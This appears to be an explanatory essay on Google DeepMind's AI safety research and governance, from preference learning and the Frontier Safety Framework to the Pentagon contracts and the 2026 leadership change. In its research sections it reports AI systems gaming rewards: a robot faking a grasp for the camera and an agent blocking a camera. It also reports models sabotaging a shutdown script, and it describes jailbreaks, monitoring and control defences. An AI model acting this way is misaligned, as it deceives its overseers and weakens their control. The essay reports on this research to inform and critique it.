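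The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games while hiding the true score from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well on most tasks as agents trained on the true score. The Atari agents had mixed results with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, they beat a standard agent that could see the score, probably because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

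People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, so the approach took little enough human effort to use on larger systems. But the agent learns to score well on the reward model, which reflects only what looked good to a person. OpenAI reported that one robot, supposed to grasp an object, learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

### The reward-modelling agenda and its recursive step

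In November 2018 Leike, Krueger, Everitt and colleagues turned the method into a long-term plan, *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*. The plan assumes that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that judging a result is easier than producing it, at least for many tasks. For example, most people can tell whether they enjoyed a novel even if they could never have written it.

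Some tasks, however, are too hard for people even to judge. Few people can tell whether a computer chip design is good by looking at it. For such tasks, the plan is to use recursive reward modelling. Developers first train agents on narrow jobs that people can judge unaided, such as estimating how much heat the chip would give off or looking for security flaws. A person then uses these agents to help judge complete designs, and those judgements train the reward model for a chip-designing agent. That agent can in turn help people judge something harder.

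The plan depends on errors not accumulating from one level to the next. A helper that misses a certain kind of flaw passes its blind spot on to every agent trained with its help. Leike and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with agents that exploit mistakes in the reward model, and they present no experiment on the recursive step.

The non-recursive part developed faster. Ibarz, Leike, Pohlen and colleagues (2018) combined preferences with human demonstrations on nine Atari games and beat pure imitation in seven. Glaese, McAleese, Trębacz and colleagues (2022) then applied preference learning to Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with a list of rules for its behaviour. When people tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind kept Sparrow as a research system. Two months after the Sparrow paper, OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with the same basic method.

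### The 2025 plan for AGI safety

In April 2025 the team published a much broader plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues. It sorts the ways in which AGI could cause severe harm into four kinds:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does something its developer would not want.
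- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment. The team expects ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, to deal with many mistakes, and leaves structural risks mostly to governance.

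"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" makes five assumptions: developers will keep using roughly the current methods; AI will not stop at human ability; nobody knows when AGI will arrive, though 2030 is plausible; AI may speed up its own development; and progress will be approximately continuous, without large sudden jumps in ability for a given increase in computing power and research effort. The last assumption matters most, because the team intends to find problems in weaker systems and fix them before stronger ones arrive. If a system suddenly became far more capable, tests on weaker systems might reveal little about it.

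To guard against misuse, the team would test whether a model has dangerous abilities. If it does, the developer should watch for abuse, limit who can use the riskiest functions, protect the model from theft, and train it to refuse harmful requests.

Developers have two lines of defence against misalignment. First, they try to build a model that shares their aims, using "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people to judge other AI systems. This method derives directly from the recursive step from 2018. For the second line of defence, developers assume that the first has failed, so they restrict the model's permissions and check its work, as they would with an employee who might be a spy.

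When the plan came out, Legg defended its emphasis on risk, telling Axios (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025) that safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere", though not among researchers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the plan's starting point, telling TechCrunch that AGI is too poorly defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. Her complaint is fair when applied to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but it matters less for the plan's defences, most of which would be useful against any capable model.

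### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent results address the weakness that the grasping robot exposed, which is that training rewards whatever looks good to the judge. Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy called MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that come much later, so an agent can discover a long scheme that no person would have approved. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer judges it to be. In one test, the designers wanted an agent to push a single box into a hole, and a camera stopped the task once it detected a box going in. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others. The MONA agent pushed in just one box, as intended. However, MONA cannot discover a good plan if the overseer fails to see its value.

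Irpan, Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues (2025) tried to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get round a model's training. They trained the model to give the disguised request the same answer it had given to the plain one. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

The team also returned to the problem of AI systems resisting shutdown. Palisade Research, a non-profit, had reported that some language models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down partway through a series of maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) reproduced this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared completely. The same instruction worked on two OpenAI models. The models had apparently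 been trying to finish the task rather than to survive. This is reassuring about those models, but it also supports the worry from 2016 that a system with no fear of death may still resist being switched off because its task is unfinished.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report an experiment on amplified oversight in which people checked facts in AI-written answers. They did much better when they were shown evidence that an AI had gathered. Adding the AI's reasoning and confidence made them trust it too much, and their overall accuracy fell. This is awkward for the recursive plan, because more help from an AI can make a human judge worse. The team is also studying debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, but had not published most of its recent experiments by July 2026.

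Other work measures whether models could deceive their overseers. Phuong, Zimmermann, Wang and colleagues (2025) built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, meaning what a model knows about itself and its surroundings. No model they tested reached a worrying level. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved three of the awareness tests almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently.

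Much of the team's effort now goes into monitoring models, including the reasoning they write out before answering. The team has also argued publicly for keeping that reasoning readable, in an essay by Shah and Dragan that was among the first on the DeepMind Institute website. Google launched the institute, a forum for research on AGI, on 16 September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*).

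### How much influence the team has had

Preference learning is the team's clearest success. Google trains Gemini using reward models built on human judgements, as most of the industry does for its chatbots. But OpenAI collaborated on the original work and made the first popular product with it, so Google might well have adopted the method even without a safety team.

A better test is whether the team could get a method into Gemini by its own efforts. The best example is its use of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect misuse. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probes in 2016, and the team adapted them for a product. The team had earlier put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split that activity into features people can understand, but these autoencoders performed poorly on practical tasks, and simple probes did better.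 Kramár, Engels, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes failed on long inputs, designed new ones that worked on them, and paired these with a slower language-model check to improve accuracy while using little computation. Google now runs such probes in public versions of Gemini. Shah and Farquhar also report that monitoring systems built with Google's security teams now cover agents used inside the company.

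Such changes take a long time. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a model like Gemini must meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage something else. He advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, because they can make only a few safety changes at a time. He also said that when critics cited jailbreaks as proof that companies could not align their models, Google DeepMind "hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks", because it did not yet think the models could do serious harm.

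The delay was partly the team's own choice. When a reader suggested in 2024 that the team do more practical safety work on current models, it replied that focusing only on this would slow its research roughly tenfold. By July 2026 the team had partly changed its mind and set up a group to work closely with Gemini's developers. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) concede that their focus on future systems probably made them late to useful work on present ones.

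Critics also think the team is too small. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson wrote that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compared the industry's spending on such jobs to a rounding error (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*). Shah had defended the team in early 2025 by saying that Google might have spent more on technical AGI safety than Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest charitable funder, though he was very unsure of this. He also estimated that his team had published about as many safety papers in 2023 and 2024 as Anthropic's, with fewer people. These are reasonable points about value for money, but Shah also said the team was much shorter of people than of computing power, and Google could afford to hire more.

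The team cannot stop a launch. Asked whether it had a veto, Shah told 80,000 Hours that its role is advisory and that Pichai's decision counts if he disagrees with a recommendation. Shah objected that the question treats the team and the company as opponents. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. He can also take a concern to Dragan, who can recommend against a launch. Her move to Gemini's post-training gives her recommendations more weight, but it also makes the person who passes on safety objections partly responsible for finishing the model.

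Several researchers gave public warnings about AI when they left in 2026. Josh Engels, who had been on the AGI safety team, said that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*, 2026). Bilal Chughtai warned that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research (Kanchwala, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, 2026). Both had worked on the probes that went into Gemini.

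Alex Turner's resignation that summer is more direct evidence of how much power the team had. Turner, a co-author of the 2025 plan, left over Google's contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner had spent months urging the company to adopt stronger restrictions and that some 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal as well, but Google still signed it.

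## The 2023 merger and what became of the commitments

The contract that Turner resigned over covers Gemini, which Google DeepMind builds for all of Google. In 2014 the founders wanted to keep a small laboratory's inventions out of weapons and surveillance. Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory in 2023, so by 2026 the same promise would have applied to Google's main AI product.

### The merger with Google Brain

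That other laboratory was Google Brain, part of the company's research division. It had worked on the Transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other modern language model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Google had the ideas and the computing power, but its two laboratories were building large language models separately, and OpenAI, a much smaller company, had the popular product and was ahead of both.

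In April 2023 Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *Google DeepMind* that DeepMind and Google's Brain team would become one unit. Until then Hassabis had run DeepMind as a separate company within Alphabet, and Jeff Dean had led Google's research division, which included Brain. Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and took charge of the most important technical projects, starting with the models that became Gemini. James Manyika, a Google executive, took over the rest of the research division. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain, would report to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind researcher.

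The April 2023 merger appeared to favor DeepMind, whose chief executive now ran Google's most advanced AI work, but it also ended any prospect of independence. Google had called off talks on independence in 2021, though in principle the founders could have reopened them. After the merger, DeepMind was no longer a separate unit that Google could release. Its researchers worked on the same models as Brain's, and a spin-out would have taken away the models Google was building to compete with ChatGPT.

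The reasons given for the merger were also hard to reconcile with an outside veto. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis wrote that the unit needed "greater speed" and had to "simplify the way we make decisions". He promised to build AI safely and responsibly, but neither he nor Pichai mentioned an ethics board. The only new board he announced was a Scientific Board, led by Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the progress and direction of research. Five of the company's own senior researchers, including Hassabis and Legg, would decide its membership. A year later, in Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited the merger with helping to speed up Gemini.

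### The internal councils

Google DeepMind now leaves safety decisions to internal councils. In February 2025, version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, named three bodies that might review a risky model: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which Legg has led; its Responsibility and Safety Council; and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. None has a publicly known outside member, whereas the founders' 3-3-3 board would have had three.

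The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is vaguer. It leaves the decision on a dangerous model to "the appropriate governance function", without naming that function or its members. Its new section on governance is a single paragraph, which states that responsibilities are "clearly defined". A researcher at GovAI, a think tank on AI policy, complained in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the section leaves out who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. Shah has partly answered this by saying that Pichai's decision prevails if he disagrees with the safety team. The councils may well do careful work, but outsiders can't check it, just as they couldn't check the work of the secret ethics board.

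### Weapons and surveillance

Google made its main promise on weapons in 2018, after staff revolted over Project Maven, when it published AI Principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In July 2018 DeepMind and its three founders also signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. They promised not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and kill targets without a person deciding.

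The AI Principles covered all of Google, but Google could rewrite them at any time. The pledge was narrower, bound only its signatories, and had no means of enforcement.

In February 2025 Google deleted the passages on weapons and surveillance. Its stated reason, quoted by The Next Web, was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Hassabis announced the change in a blog post written with Manyika. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on it, including on national security.

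This is a serious argument for doing some military work, because a company that refuses all of it leaves that work to less scrupulous competitors, and possibly to other countries' armed forces. But it isn't a reason for Google to drop its promise on surveillance, which had ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms. Google could have permitted defence work and kept that promise.

The contracts had begun earlier, but they grew quickly afterwards. Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, while the old principles were still in force. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for its staff that ran on Gemini. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for unclassified work to a Pentagon workforce of three million.

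In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* describes this as an amendment to an existing $200 million contract and notes that such networks are used for sensitive work, including mission planning and weapons targeting. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance "without human oversight", and states that Google cannot "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

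Taken literally, the first clause is compatible with the 2018 pledge, because a weapon under human oversight is not fully autonomous. But the second clause makes the first hard to rely on, because Google has no veto if it disagrees with the Pentagon about how much oversight is enough. Andreas Kirsch, the Google DeepMind researcher who called the contract the litmus test of Hassabis's approach, dismissed its restrictions as "meaningless weasel words". That is probably too strong, since written restrictions at least give Google grounds to complain. But they are much weaker than the weapons ban the founders reportedly obtained in 2014. Without the ban's wording, outsiders can't tell whether the contract breaks it.

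In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The withdrawal is the best evidence that internal review at Google can still stop a project. It also suggests that Google is unwilling to build weapons itself but is willing to supply a general model to people who may use it to plan an attack.

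### Staff letters and the union

On 27 April 2026, during the talks on classified work, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse the work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signatories included over 20 directors and vice presidents. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". News of the signed deal came out the next day.

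In 2018, a petition with thousands of signatures and threats of resignation led Google to reverse its position on Maven. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff no longer have that leverage. Management responded to the new protest with a memo saying that Google "proudly" works with the military.

Google had a commercial reason to sign. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed similar agreements. When Anthropic would not drop its own restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the armed forces to stop using its products. Anthropic's case also shows that a leading AI company could refuse and stay in business.

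In May 2026 a group of Google DeepMind employees in London began a campaign for union recognition, the first formal attempt to unionize a leading AI laboratory. The Pentagon deal was the immediate cause, but Nolan traces the campaign to the deletion of the weapons passage in February 2025. The employees' other complaints included Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021.

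Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides were arguing about which employees the union would represent. Recognition would give staff a legal right to bargain, mainly over pay, hours and holidays, so it would not by itself give them a say over military customers. It would, though, make an organised protest harder to ignore than a letter.

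### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's most detailed current promise about dangerous AI. Google published it in May 2024 and has revised it three times.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Added an approach to models that might deceive their overseers |
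| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation; extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Added lower "tracked" levels; raised security standards; merged misalignment with AI research |

Version 3.1 was the one in force at the end of July 2026, according to Google DeepMind's list.

The framework is built around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no further precautions. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks, for instance, when it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The most demanding level, for AI research, is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the cost of employing that team.

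Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company, except in low-risk trials such as those with a small group of trusted testers. Since a model may improve between rounds of tests, Google also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level. When a model crosses that threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

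If a model reaches a critical level, Google draws on the defences in the safety team's 2025 plan, such as monitoring and protection against theft. Staff then write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The unnamed governance function must accept it before Google releases the model. For models that can speed up AI research, the same rule applies to high-risk uses inside Google.

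The tracked levels introduced in April 2026 start this process earlier, at significant rather than severe harm. One covers stealth and situational awareness, which the safety team had been measuring. A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. GovAI's reviewer welcomed the earlier trigger and the stricter security, but found the definition of this level vague and saw no indication of which tests would show whether a model had reached it.

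The framework leaves Google several ways to proceed with a model that reaches a critical level. Google can keep developing the model, because the safety case is required for deployment but not for further training. It can also conclude that releasing the model adds little risk if another company already offers an equally dangerous one with weaker safeguards. This is partly reasonable, since withholding one model would achieve little if a similar one were freely available. But if every company reasoned this way, they would all end up with the standards of the least careful one.

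Google places a similar condition on security. It recommends a high level of protection against theft for a model that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole industry would have to adopt it. The framework also defines misuse as harm by "threat actors". A government customer acting under a lawful contract is presumably not one, so the framework offers little protection against the uses that worried Turner. Google can also revise the framework at any time, as it did the AI Principles.

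### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clearest test of these newer commitments. Google released the model in late March 2025 and described it as the company's most capable yet, but did not publish a safety report with it.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes commitments Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. That October, it accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7 countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included explaining how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models.

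Google DeepMind replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer questions about whether British or American government evaluators had examined the model. About three weeks after the launch, it published a six-page model card describing the model's abilities and limits.

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. TIME reported that they accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments and wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) also covered the letter. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), the signatories wanted Google to clarify its commitments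 on deployment and on working with government testers, and to give a timetable for publishing its safety evaluations.

Google denied breaking its word. Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter* summarises Google's position that it had published a model card and that a fuller technical report would follow. Google had also labelled the March version experimental. The commitments as Nolan and Kahn quote them contain no deadline, so on a strict reading Google was late but not in breach. This is a weak defence, because a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and members of the public used this one for weeks without it.

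Google did better with its next major model, publishing Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025, the same month it released the model. The lawmakers' letter may have contributed, and so may California and the European Union, which were by then turning parts of these voluntary promises into legal duties.

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index placed Google DeepMind in the middle of the field, with a C. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, so no company did well.

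### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) published their memos to staff as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Google did not appoint a new chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including Gemini, as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean left the same day to start his own company.

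Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years and had led the work on the Atari program (Constantin, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, 2026). But he had been moving closer to Google's management for some time. In June 2025 Pichai made him Google's chief AI architect, a new job reporting directly to him (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025), and Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in California.

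Google said that the change came about because Hassabis wanted to return to science, and that he had been handing over consumer AI and Gemini for a year. Engineers at Google DeepMind told Fortune that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates and that prominent researchers had left. One engineer thought these troubles had hastened a shift of power to California. Both explanations could be true, since Hassabis never much liked running a large organisation and may have had less reason to keep the job when it was going badly.

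Three engineers told Fortune that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying the company remained committed to London and that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

The change matters for safety because Hassabis had chosen to rely on personal influence rather than formal structures. As chief executive, he was in charge of Gemini and could argue about its releases from that position. He now has to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, neither of whom has to follow his advice. If he really had been withdrawing for a year, his influence over Gemini was already shrinking when Google signed the Pentagon contract, which might help explain why the contract went ahead.

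One reason for optimism is that Hassabis's new role is a promotion as well as a step back from running the lab. As Alphabet's chief scientist, he may have more say over long-term strategy than he would if he were occupied with overdue products, and he told staff that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". Pichai already had the final word on releases, so the formal chain of command has changed less than the titles suggest. But the lab is no longer run by a founder who had spent years arguing with Google about safety.

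In their August memos, Pichai and Hassabis did not assign anyone responsibility for safety. Shah's team kept its advisory role, and Legg remained chief AGI scientist.

The founders' most visible new role is at the DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis, Legg and Manyika direct. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) describes a platform for essays whose authors "will not always agree". Around its launch in September, Legg said that a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of the most advanced models was "worth considering". Hassabis and Legg can make such arguments publicly through the institute, but its essays carry a notice that they "should not be read as Google’s official view".
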